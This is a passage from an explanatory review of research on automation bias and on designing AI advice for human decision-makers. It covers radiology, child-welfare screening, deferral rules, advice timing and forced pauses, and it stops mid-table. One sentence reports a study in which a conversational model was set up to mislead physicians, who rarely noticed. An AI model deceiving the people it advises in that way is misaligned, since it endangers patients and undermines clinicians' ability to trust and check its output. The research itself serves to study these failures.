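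In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans, both with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the marks and 23.3% with them. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so experience may not protect people as completely as this suggests. But *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, also found that experts and people with more confidence in themselves were less likely to follow wrong advice.

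People sometimes take advice they doubt. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but accepted half of the wrong ones.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

The radiologists had to choose a category, but many operators can instead leave a case undecided and refer it to someone else. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether wrong advice affects people's willingness to decline to answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline. Some could see answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language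 model. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and the model got them wrong almost every time.

The table shows how often people declined to answer when no money was at stake.

| Experiment | How the advice appeared | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request, recorded | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request, recorded | 17% | 1% |
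| 3 | On request, recorded | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | Automatically, recorded | 35% | 1% |

People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, 9.2% compared with 27.5% without it. Some of them must therefore have given a wrong answer to a question they would have got right alone. In Experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it, and an operator that confident has little reason to ask a colleague to check.

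Some participants in the last three experiments gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In Experiment 2, these incentives reduced requests for advice from 5.44 to 4.93 per six questions and raised the accuracy of people with AI access from 10% to 17%. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in the other two experiments. But since nearly all the advice was wrong, anything that made people use it less would have made them more accurate. The experiments can't show whether the incentives made people better at telling good advice from bad or only made them use advice less. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that they did not test whether advice that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

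### Call screeners who overrode a faulty score

De-Arteaga and colleagues found better results outside the laboratory. Call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a model that used public records to score each case from 1 to 20 for the risk of later harm. If the model predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and workers could skip the investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

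The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the model had calculated some scores from incomplete histories. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what they had done up to December 2017.

Workers used the model, investigating 71% of the cases that belonged in the mandatory group, compared with 58% of similar cases before they had the model. But they often departed from it when its score was wrong. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the cases scored too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had been right to worry.

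Workers corrected scores that were too high less consistently than scores that were too low. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those that the fault had wrongly labelled mandatory. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no such clear pattern for overestimates at lower scores. The workers thus avoided many omission errors but fewer commission errors.

The workers had heard the call, could open the county's records, and had learned to make these decisions before there was a score, while participants in the film experiments could check a fluent answer only against their memories. But the radiologists in the mammogram study also had training and could examine the image, and wrong advice still misled them. The most important difference may be that the workers had information the model lacked, whereas a radiologist who disagrees with a category has only a different reading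 of the same image. The fault had turned parts of a family's history into zeros, but the correct history was still in the records, much like the broken leg in the Professor Glotz example.

The form of the advice also differed. A risk score is a hint by the test of complete belief, because it leaves open whether to investigate, while a BI-RADS category settles the rating the radiologist has to give. We can't tell from the comparison whether this mattered, because the two settings differed in so many other ways. The workers may also have overridden scores without noticing that they were wrong, by giving more weight to an alarming call. This would protect a child just as well, but the workers wouldn't learn anything about the model from it.

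### Learning that the adviser is unreliable

A few visible mistakes should be enough to change an operator's mind about a model. Suppose an operator thinks a model's accuracy is equally likely to be 80% or 50%. An error is 2.5 times as likely if the accuracy is 50% (0.5/0.2), so each error multiplies the odds in favour of 50% by 2.5. After four errors in a row, those odds are about 39 to 1. But the operator can do this calculation only if they know the answers were wrong.

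*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this knowledge matters. Participants answered reasoning questions with two possible answers, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for one of the answers. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, always wrong, or right half the time.

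When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed consistently right models 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. Without this feedback, they followed consistently right models 38% of the time and consistently wrong ones 48%. They evidently couldn't tell from the conversations alone whether their model was consistently right or consistently wrong.

Even with feedback, many participants followed a model that had always been wrong. In the first experiment, 61% of those whose model had missed all four previous questions still adopted its answer to the fifth, on which they felt unsure. With two possible answers, a model that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the opposite answer. Participants rated the consistently wrong model as often incorrect, so many had noticed its errors but had not used them to choose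 the other answer. They also thought it about equally likely that the model had made honest mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) found in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* that physicians rarely noticed when a model was set up to mislead them.

People may also keep the same opinion of an adviser after learning that it was wrong. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who used AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the rating did not change. When ratings did change, they changed by about as much as the laws of probability imply they should. The data can't show whether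 people who kept the same rating had learned nothing or had changed their opinion too little to bother moving the slider.

People who judge a model's accuracy better don't necessarily behave differently either. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people who received information about an AI's performance judged its accuracy better for one kind of recommendation, but overall they responded to its advice almost the same way as other people did.

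### Physicians who saw the outcomes

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians could learn that a model was wrong from what happened to their patients. Across two experiments, 223 physicians imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. Each saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, and was told only whether an AI system had classed the patient as highly or "lowly" sensitive to the drug. After deciding whether to give the drug, the physician saw whether the patient had recovered.

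A patient's class had no effect on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each class, from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

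| Experiment | Class given by the AI | Patients given the drug | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians gave the drug much more often to patients the AI had classed as highly sensitive, and at the end they still believed it worked better for those patients. In the first experiment, they therefore withheld the drug from many patients who would have benefited. In the second, they also believed the drug worked, although it was useless.

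When physicians acted on the AI's classes, it became harder for them to see evidence that the classes were wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the other 30. At the true recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first class and 14 in the second would recover, because the physician gave the drug to more patients in the first class. A physician who counted recoveries without considering who had received the drug would think the AI was right.

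This can't explain the second experiment, in which about 21 patients in each class would recover whatever the physician did. The average physician would see about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after taking the drug, but only 8 of the others. Vinas and colleagues point to causal illusion, a tendency to believe that one thing causes another because the two often occur together. To find out that the drug was useless, the physicians had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but they left only 6 or 7 of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

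The 105 physicians' ratings favoured the "highly sensitive" class by an average of 18.5 points, and the small sample of 60 patients does not explain this. With about 27 treated patients in one class and 17 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap in recovery rates of more than 14 percentage points about a third of the time. But these gaps would favour each class equally often, so they would roughly cancel out across the physicians.

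The physicians had some reason to believe the classes. Nobody told them that the AI might be unreliable, and doctors usually work with classifications that others have tested. Someone who starts with a strong belief should need evidence from more than a few dozen patients to give it up. Vinas and colleagues think that a warning that the system was experimental might have led physicians to take the outcomes more seriously. Neither how reliable the physicians thought the AI was nor their general attitude towards AI had a significant effect on how they prescribed.

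The experiments had no group that saw the same patients without classes, and real doctors know far more about a patient than one label. The problem may not be specific to AI. In an earlier study by the same researchers, members of the public made the same mistakes when the researchers had not explicitly said that the classes came from an AI.

In other experiments, people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it err, which seems to conflict with these results. But those participants learned how accurate each forecast was. Here, a single patient's outcome could not clearly show that the AI was wrong, because some "highly sensitive" patients would fail to recover even if it were right. The physicians could detect the error only by comparing recovery rates across many patients. Many real predictions, such as a risk of stroke or a chance of reoffending, can also be checked only across many cases.

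### Errors that remain after the help ends

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used a task in which people could see every error for themselves. Participants looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether a patient had a fictitious disease by judging which colour was more common. A simulated AI was right about every kind of sample except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always got wrong.

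In the first experiment, the 85 students who had the AI's advice misclassified an average of 2.21 of the 10 critical samples each, compared with 0.69 for the 84 students without it. The next two experiments used participants recruited online and tested what happened when the advice stopped or started partway through. The table shows the share of critical samples that each group misclassified.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
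|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI help, then none | 35% | 18% |
| 2 | No help in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | AI help, then none | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | No help, then AI help | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake when they later worked without it. They also tended to give new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never classified, the answer it had wrongly given to the critical samples. They seem to have learned the false rule behind the AI's errors. Vicente and Matute suggest that some may instead have needed time to start paying close attention again. That would fit the partial recovery in Experiment 2 better than the lack of a significant recovery in Experiment 3.

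Practicing without the AI did not protect people from its wrong advice. In Experiment 3, those who worked alone first got 7% of the critical samples wrong, but 37% once the AI began to advise them. People also made more errors on these samples as they continued to work with its help.

When asked afterwards, 58% of those who had used the AI in Experiment 2 said they had noticed errors in its advice, as did 80.7% of participants in Experiment 3. To use that knowledge, they would have had to recognise which samples the AI got wrong, or check them all.

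This matters when an operator is expected to take over if a model fails. An operator who has absorbed the model's errors will still make them after the model is removed.

### Would hints make people more robust?

The case for hints as a protection against wrong advice can be set out as three premises:

1. People can often tell the right answer if they look carefully at the case.
2. A hint makes them look, whereas a verdict lets them stop looking.
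3. People who get hints still benefit from correct advice.

If all three are true, hints should improve discrimination.

#### Can people tell if they look?

People without help classified about 94% of the critical tissue samples correctly, so those who followed the AI's wrong advice could mostly have found the right answer on their own.

People can't remember the colour of a uniform if they never noticed it. Unaided participants got 27.5% of the film questions right, and participants in Jones and colleagues' study got 49% of theirs right, when guessing would have given them 50%. Looking more closely at such questions might make people less sure of a wrong answer, which has some value if they can decline to answer, but it wouldn't often give them the right one.

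The premise is therefore weakest on hard cases. It is stronger when the case is hard for the model but not for the person, or when the person has information that the model lacks, as the call workers did.

#### Do hints make people look?

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) tracked the gaze of three radiologists as they read 180 chest X-rays, with and without boxes around suspicious areas. When a box correctly marked a growth, the radiologists found it sooner and then kept searching. They spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

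This is only modest support for the premise. All three radiologists read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so some of the extra time may have come from doing the task for the first time. Matsumoto and colleagues also cite a mammogram study by Gommers and colleagues that found the opposite effect on coverage. With AI support, readers looked longer at the lesions but at less of the breast overall.

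Looking longer also didn't always protect the radiologists from errors. On 12 healthy X-rays with a false box, one radiologist's accuracy fell from 58.3% without boxes to 16.7% with them. On 12 X-rays where the boxes missed a growth, it fell from 66.7% to 16.7%. The other two lost some accuracy on the false boxes but did slightly better on the missed growths. The radiologist the boxes misled most read the fastest and agreed with them most often, and so seems to have used them as verdicts.

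In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed their ratings of mammograms after seeing AI output. Sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. When their confidence changed but their rating didn't, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

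The physicians' experiments are evidence against the premise. "Highly sensitive" counts as a hint under the test of complete belief, because someone who fully believes it must still decide whether to give the drug. This hint didn't lead the physicians to examine the outcomes closely. But they had no other information when deciding on each patient, so a hint could hardly have encouraged them to look at the case.

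Other measures can also encourage people to examine a case themselves while still showing them the AI's recommendation. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people whose trust in an AI was high had to wait 10 seconds between seeing its recommendation and making a decision. The pause reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Zheng and colleagues cite other research in which measures that encouraged deliberation reduced over-reliance, although people liked those measures less.

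Having operators commit to an answer before seeing the advice may also help. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors diagnosed images of the ear, saw a model's diagnosis and could then change their own. They disagreed with the model 499 times. If each image had one correct diagnosis, the published counts imply that in those cases the doctors accepted at least 84% of the right advice and at most 33% of the wrong advice, which gives a d′ of at least 1.4. The doctors were fairly good at telling which recommendations to reject, even though the recommendations were firm.

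#### Does the benefit of correct advice survive?

People who ignore hints can look robust because they also ignore the wrong ones. The example of 100 cases shows the difference between ignoring a hint and using it well. The acceptance rates below are invented and apply to the 38 cases where the operator and the model disagree.

| Form of advice | Right advice accepted (of 24) | Wrong advice accepted (of 14) | Cases right (of 100) |
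|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 80% | 60% | 80.8 |
| Hint that people often ignore | 40% | 30% | 75.4 |
| Hint that makes people check | 70% | 20% | 84.0 |

Both hints reduce over-reliance by at least half, but one lowers the operator's number of right answers by more than 5, while the other raises it by about 3. An experiment that includes only wrong advice would make both hints look successful.

The evidence suggests that some of the benefit survives, but not all. The non-experts in the hotline experiment may have avoided the model's bias mainly by ignoring its flags. The trade-off was better in fact-checking. When the fact-checker was right, evidence without a verdict kept a little over half the gain from evidence with reasoning and verdicts, although this benefit did not hold up in the later wave.

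When a model is very accurate, making people less responsive to all its advice does more harm than good. With the model's help, the doctors who examined ear images corrected 384 of their initial errors. They also replaced 46 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, but the model had disagreed with their initial diagnosis in only 13 of those cases. If hints had halved the doctors' response to all advice, the doctors would have made about 190 fewer corrections and avoided only 6 or 7 mistakes.

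Experts already miss some of the benefit of correct advice because they disregard it, and less forceful advice, such as hints, would probably make this worse. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for signs of disease in Barrett's esophagus, a condition of the gullet, and disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of all cases. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the AI.

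#### Do hints help people learn?

The three premises are about overriding advice, and they aren't enough to support an argument about learning. An operator who draws their own conclusion from a hint can compare it with the outcome, which might help them notice when the hint was misleading. But an operator who misinterprets a good hint may blame the hint, and one who misinterprets a bad hint may never find out that it was bad. A wrong verdict is easier to recognise, because anyone who knows the answer can see that the verdict doesn't match it.

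None of the learning experiments described here settles this, because none compared hints with verdicts. Jones and colleagues tested what they call static hints, but these named an answer as correct, so they were firm recommendations. A suitable experiment would give one group verdicts and another hints from the same model, tell both groups the right answer after each case, and then change the model so that it failed on one recognisable kind of case. Researchers could then measure how many failures each group saw before it stopped following the model on those cases, whether it kept following the model's good advice on the others, and whether it repeated the model's errors after the model was gone.

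## Choosing when the model should advise

Developers can also protect operators from wrong advice by withholding advice in some cases. They can't know in advance which advice is wrong, but a model often does badly on some recognisable kinds of case, and operators may do better on those without its advice. Developers can also choose whether operators see advice before or after making a first judgment.

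### The value of advice on one case

Advice can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Using the hit rate (HR) and false-alarm rate (FAR) as before, the expected gain in accuracy is

value of advice = P(operator wrong, model right) · HR − P(operator right, model wrong) · FAR

In the example of 100 cases, the two probabilities are 0.24 and 0.14. With the average acceptance rates from Berger and colleagues, the value is 0.24 × 0.34 − 0.14 × 0.20 = 0.054, a gain of about 5 points.

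Now suppose the cases are photos, and the model classifies only 40% of the night photos correctly, while the operator still classifies 70% correctly. If their errors are independent, only the model is right on 12% of the night photos and only the operator on 42%. The value is 0.12 × 0.34 − 0.42 × 0.20 = −0.043, so the advice lowers the operator's accuracy by about 4 points. Advice would help this operator if the model were right more than about 58% of the time. That is below the operator's own 70%, so a less accurate model can still help if the operator can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

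Suppose 20 of the 100 photos are night photos, and the model gets 90% of the other 80 right, so its overall accuracy is still 80%. The table shows how many photos each of two operators would get right.

| Operator | Advice on all 100 photos | Advice on the 80 day photos only |
|---|---|---|
| Average rates from Berger and colleagues | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Accepts all advice | 80.0 | 86.0 |

Withholding advice helps the second operator much more, because the first already rejects most of the bad advice. The calculation assumes that people accept advice at the same rates when they see less of it, which may not be true.

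In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) define the value of information more broadly, as the fall in people's error rate on a case when they see the extra information. This definition also covers hints. They prove that if a developer can show the information on only a limited share of cases, the best rule is to show it where its value is highest and never where its value is negative. Nobody can observe this value directly, because the same person can't judge a case afresh both with and without help, so the researchers estimated it from different people's decisions.

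They compared this rule with a simpler one that shows advice on the cases that are hardest for a classifier. The test used emails that people had classified as genuine or fraudulent, some with a model's advice and some without. People were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% with it. Showing advice on up to 30% of emails, chosen by the estimated value of the advice, gave an accuracy of about 81%. The simpler rule never did better than showing no advice. Difficulty is a poor guide to the value of advice because a case that is hard for the person may be just as hard for the model.

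### Using the operator's first answer

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a system that uses a person's first answer to decide whether to advise them. They recruited 1,096 people online, who each read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants. For each defendant, participants estimated the chance that the person would miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. A risk model also made an estimate. A second model, the advising policy, used the case and both estimates to predict whether the risk model's estimate would be closer than the participant's to what happened. If so, participants saw that estimate and could revise their own. Otherwise they went straight to the next defendant.

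The policy was trained on 6,250 estimates that 250 people made in an earlier experiment, in which the risk model was more accurate than the person a third of the time. The new experiment compared five groups by 1 minus the Brier score, so higher scores are better.

| Group | When participants saw advice | Advice adopted exactly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | Never | – | 0.719 |
| Random | On a random quarter of cases | 68% | 0.755 |
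| Always | After every first estimate | 31% | 0.770 |
| Learned | When the policy predicted it would help (37% of cases) | 74% | 0.781 |
| Perfect | Whenever the risk model was in fact closer | 72% | 0.825 |

The learned policy did significantly better than constant advice, but slightly worse than the risk model alone, which scored about 0.80. These scores are less impressive than they look, because someone who estimated a 30% risk for every defendant would have scored about 0.78. That estimate is close to the actual rate, since about 33% of the defendants in the experiment broke their release terms.

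The learned and constant groups also saw differently worded advice, in addition to getting it at different times. The learned group read that their current estimate was "likely to have high error" and that the assistant advised them to "improve" it, while the constant group saw only the risk model's estimate. The firmer wording may explain some of the difference in how often people adopted the advice. But the random group saw neutral wording and still adopted 68% of the advice, and people in that group who happened to get less advice followed it more, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect.

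The perfect group's score is probably unachievable, because always choosing correctly when to advise would require knowing the outcome in advance. For example, if a participant estimates a 60% chance that a defendant will violate the release terms and the risk model estimates 40%, the model's estimate is closer only when the defendant complies.

This also suggests how the learned policy improved the score. Most defendants keep to their terms, so the lower of two risk estimates is usually closer, and a policy trained this way will tend to push estimates down. Under the learned policy, participants rated 23% of harmless defendants high-risk, down from 38% with constant advice, but they also rated 51% of violators low-risk, up from 42%, so whether the change is an improvement depends on how bad each error is.

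The learned policy also seems to have helped people learn. Their first estimates were at least as close as the risk model's 62% of the time, compared with 58% under constant advice and 52% with no advice, and this share rose during the experiment. As people improved, the policy advised them less. But the improvement in first estimates was weak when measured against what the defendants actually did.

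Constant advice also made people's estimates more like those of the risk model, which never estimated a risk of 0%. Participants without advice estimated 0% risk 10.5% of the time, and were more accurate than usual when they did. This share fell to 2.2% under constant advice but was 11% under the learned policy. Selective advice may therefore preserve more of operators' own judgment, which they need to catch the model's errors.

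### How people treat rarer advice

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether withholding advice on some decisions changes how people treat the advice they do get. They had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. One group got advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, and then got no advice on two randomly chosen decisions. Both groups got the same kind of advice on the last two decisions.

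Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, those who had experienced gaps in the advice accepted 53% of the final advice, compared with 38% of those who had not. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68% with gaps and 73% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The gaps were random and all the advice was sound, so the gaps can't have worked by removing bad advice. The experiment therefore shows a change in response bias, but it can't show whether people became better at telling good advice from bad.

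The self-rated experts also found the task less demanding when the model sometimes withheld advice, and Wolczynski and colleagues think this is why the experts stayed receptive. But the researchers estimate that the reduced demand explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

An operator could instead decide when to ask for advice. Giacchetta and colleagues compared this with their own rule for when to show advice, in two experiments with 545 people. When classifying blurry images, people were right 80% of the time with the rule and 77% when they chose for themselves. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, which is not a significant difference. People followed 96% of the email advice they requested but only 85% of the advice they hadn't requested. Someone who asks for advice is probably already unsure, so this doesn't prove that people resent unrequested advice. Still, people in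 the rule group would have classified 85% of the emails correctly if they had always followed the advice they were shown.

### Passing cases to a person

Under deferral, the simplest way to choose which cases to pass to a person is to set thresholds on the model's score. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used a model that scores wildlife camera photos between 0 and 1 for whether they contain an animal. The system passes a photo to a person if its score falls between two thresholds. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds to find the one that gave the highest accuracy without passing on more than a set share of photos. A person was right on 96.1% of the photos and the model on 97.2%, while a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 99.4%.

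The best rule depends on the person as well as the model. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that if all errors are equally bad, the model should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. For example, a model that is 64% sure should pass the case to an expert who gets 70% of such cases right, but not to one who gets 60%.

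A developer could train a classifier, train a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag instead train one network that has an output for each class and an extra output for "defer". The outputs are positive and add up to 1. For a training case with right answer y and expert's answer m, the network tries to minimise

loss = −log p(y) − [m = y] · log p(defer)

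The bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. When the expert was wrong, the network can reduce its loss only by raising the output for the right class. When the expert was right, raising the output for "defer" also reduces the loss. With ideal training, "defer" gets the largest output exactly when the best rule would defer. For example, if two classes have probabilities of 64% and 36% and the expert is right 70% of the time, the outputs for the two classes and "defer" are in the ratio 64 : 36 : 70, or about 38%, 21% and 41%, so the network defers.

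Training both parts together lets a small network concentrate on the cases the expert finds hard. In one test, a simulated expert classified five of ten image categories perfectly and guessed on the others. With 2,000 training images, the combined system was right 70.1% of the time, versus 62.3% when the classifier and the model of the expert were trained separately. With the full training set, the advantage averaged about 1 percentage point across experts who knew different numbers of categories. Most of the experts in the paper were simulated, so these tests can't show how people respond when a model passes them its hardest cases.

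Deferring to a person helps only if the model's confidence is accurate and the person makes different errors from the model. In the earlier example of a model with two levels of confidence, leaving the 50 less certain cases to the operator raised the number of correct answers from 80 to 83. If the model overconfidently reported 90% for those cases, it would not defer them, and there would be no gain. There would also be no gain if the operator were only as accurate as the model on those cases.

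Even a rule that raises accuracy can distribute errors less fairly. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on tweets that might be offensive. They measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier and 3 for a simulated expert, but 45 when a system chose between them by comparing their confidence.

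An operator who sees only the deferred cases also cannot catch the model's mistakes on the others. Selective advice avoids this problem because the operator still judges every case, but it saves less work.

### Advice before or after a first answer

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the timing of a model's advice with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the model's output from the start, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis.

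When the model flagged a finding, people who saw its advice from the start agreed with it in 71% of their diagnoses, compared with 65% for people who answered before seeing the advice. The table covers the findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the reference answers are most reliable.

| Order | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from the start | 96% | 62% |
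| First answer, then advice | 94% | 66% |

At these rates, having radiologists answer before they see the model's advice improves accuracy only if the model is wrong more than a third of the time. This model was right on 94% of all findings, and radiologists' overall accuracy was 91% when they saw the advice from the start and 90% when they answered first. There were too few radiologists to establish a small difference in accuracy from either the table or the overall figures.

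Radiologists who gave a diagnosis before seeing the model's advice rarely used it. They changed 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and revised only about 5% of those that conflicted with the model. Since the model was more accurate than they were, they seem to have relied on it too little. The result also suggests that experiments that ask for a first answer may understate how much people would rely on advice shown from the start.

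Radiologists who answered first took about as long as those who didn't. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, though times varied so much between people that the study could have missed a real difference. However, the radiologists who answered first rated the model as less useful.

People don't always over-rely on advice they see from the start. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 132 people sort distorted photos of everyday things into 16 categories. Participants saw the model's confidence in each category alongside the photo and learned the right answer after every trial. They improved even with a model that was less accurate than they were, and their scores came close to what they would have been if an answer counted as correct whenever either the person or the model was right.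 But people are good at recognising everyday things, and the participants had 192 trials with advice in which to learn the model's weaknesses. A radiologist who reads a hard scan and waits months for the outcome has neither advantage.

### Forced pauses

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested other ways of making people think before they accept advice. Participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with its confidence. Others had to give a first answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. Each of the 199 participants tried two of the designs.

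| Ingredient to replace | Right when the AI was wrong | Right on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Immediate advice | 8% | 56% |
| First answer, wait or click | 27% | 57% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, the measures that slowed people down more than tripled their accuracy, though they still did much worse than they would have without AI. Over-reliance, which here meant choosing the AI's wrong ingredient, fell from 64% to 48%. The three measures did not differ significantly.

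Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, the figures imply that people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the advice was right, which cancelled out most of the gain when it was wrong. If those rates held with other models, forced pauses would lower overall accuracy if the model was right more than roughly 80% of the time.

People found the slower designs more complex. They also reported slightly less trust in the AI and less desire to use the system, although those differences were not significant. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when its advice was wrong. A developer who relies on satisfaction ratings could therefore choose a design that makes over-reliance worse.

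A 30-second wait on each of 100 cases adds up to 50 minutes, so it makes more sense to pause only on the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong.

### Silence as a signal

Withholding advice differs from having no model, because operators still know the model exists and may draw a conclusion from the lack of advice.

In the experiment with defendants, the learned policy gave no advice in 63% of cases. In about 79% of those cases, the participant's first estimate was at least as accurate as the risk model's, compared with 63% of all cases. The lack of advice was therefore some evidence that the first estimate was good, but in the other 21% of cases without advice, the risk model's estimate was more accurate.

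If software marks only suspected tumours, an unmarked scan suggests that it found none. But a system may instead withhold advice because it is unsure, in which case the operator has reason to take more care. An operator who takes an unsure model's silence to mean that it found nothing may make an omission error.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found signs of this among 259 clinicians who treated fictional patients based on real cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or any combination of them, and each illness needed its own treatment. A model scored each illness separately. For some clinicians, the system replaced the model's wrong scores, and a few right ones, with a message that "the model defers to you". These clinicians had first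 confirmed that such a message did not indicate whether the patient had the illness.

On decisions where the model tended to be wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the model's scores. Withholding the scores recovered part of this loss, but clinicians then failed to give needed treatment significantly more often than without AI, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before. They may have read the missing score as a sign that the illness was absent, despite the instructions, or hesitated to treat without the model's support. Jabbour and colleagues point out that failing to treat may do more harm here than treating unnecessarily, so a rule for withholding advice should not count the two errors as equal.

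People responded better to deferral in a study by Bondi and colleagues, judging wildlife photos more accurately when they knew that the model had deferred but didn't see its prediction. They may have looked more carefully at a photo once they knew it was difficult. The photos involved a single question, whereas the clinicians saw scores for some illnesses beside a gap for another and may have read the gap as a negative result.

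These results make the value of advice harder to estimate. Giacchetta and colleagues trained their rule on decisions by people who had no assistance, and assumed that people would decide the same way when the system withheld advice. If clinicians miss more illness when a system withholds advice than when they have no system, that assumption makes withholding look safer than it is. A developer can avoid this by collecting the comparison data from people who know that the system sometimes withholds advice.

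## Whether an advised person does better than the model or the person alone

Operators who are more accurate with a model's advice than without it may still be less accurate than the model. In the example of 100 cases, an operator who accepts advice at average rates goes from 70 right answers to about 75, while the model alone gets 80. Complementarity requires the operator and the model together to be more accurate than either alone.

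advice helps the operator: accuracy with advice > pH

complementarity: accuracy with advice > max(pH, pAI)

Which comparison matters depends on whether the model could decide by itself. If the law requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is with the person alone, and an improvement from 70 to 75 right answers is worth having. If the model could decide by itself, involving the operator means paying a salary and getting five fewer right answers, so it needs some other justification.

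### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. To compare experiments that scored performance differently, the paper used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

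People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

| Experiments | Together, compared with the better party alone (g) |
|---|---|
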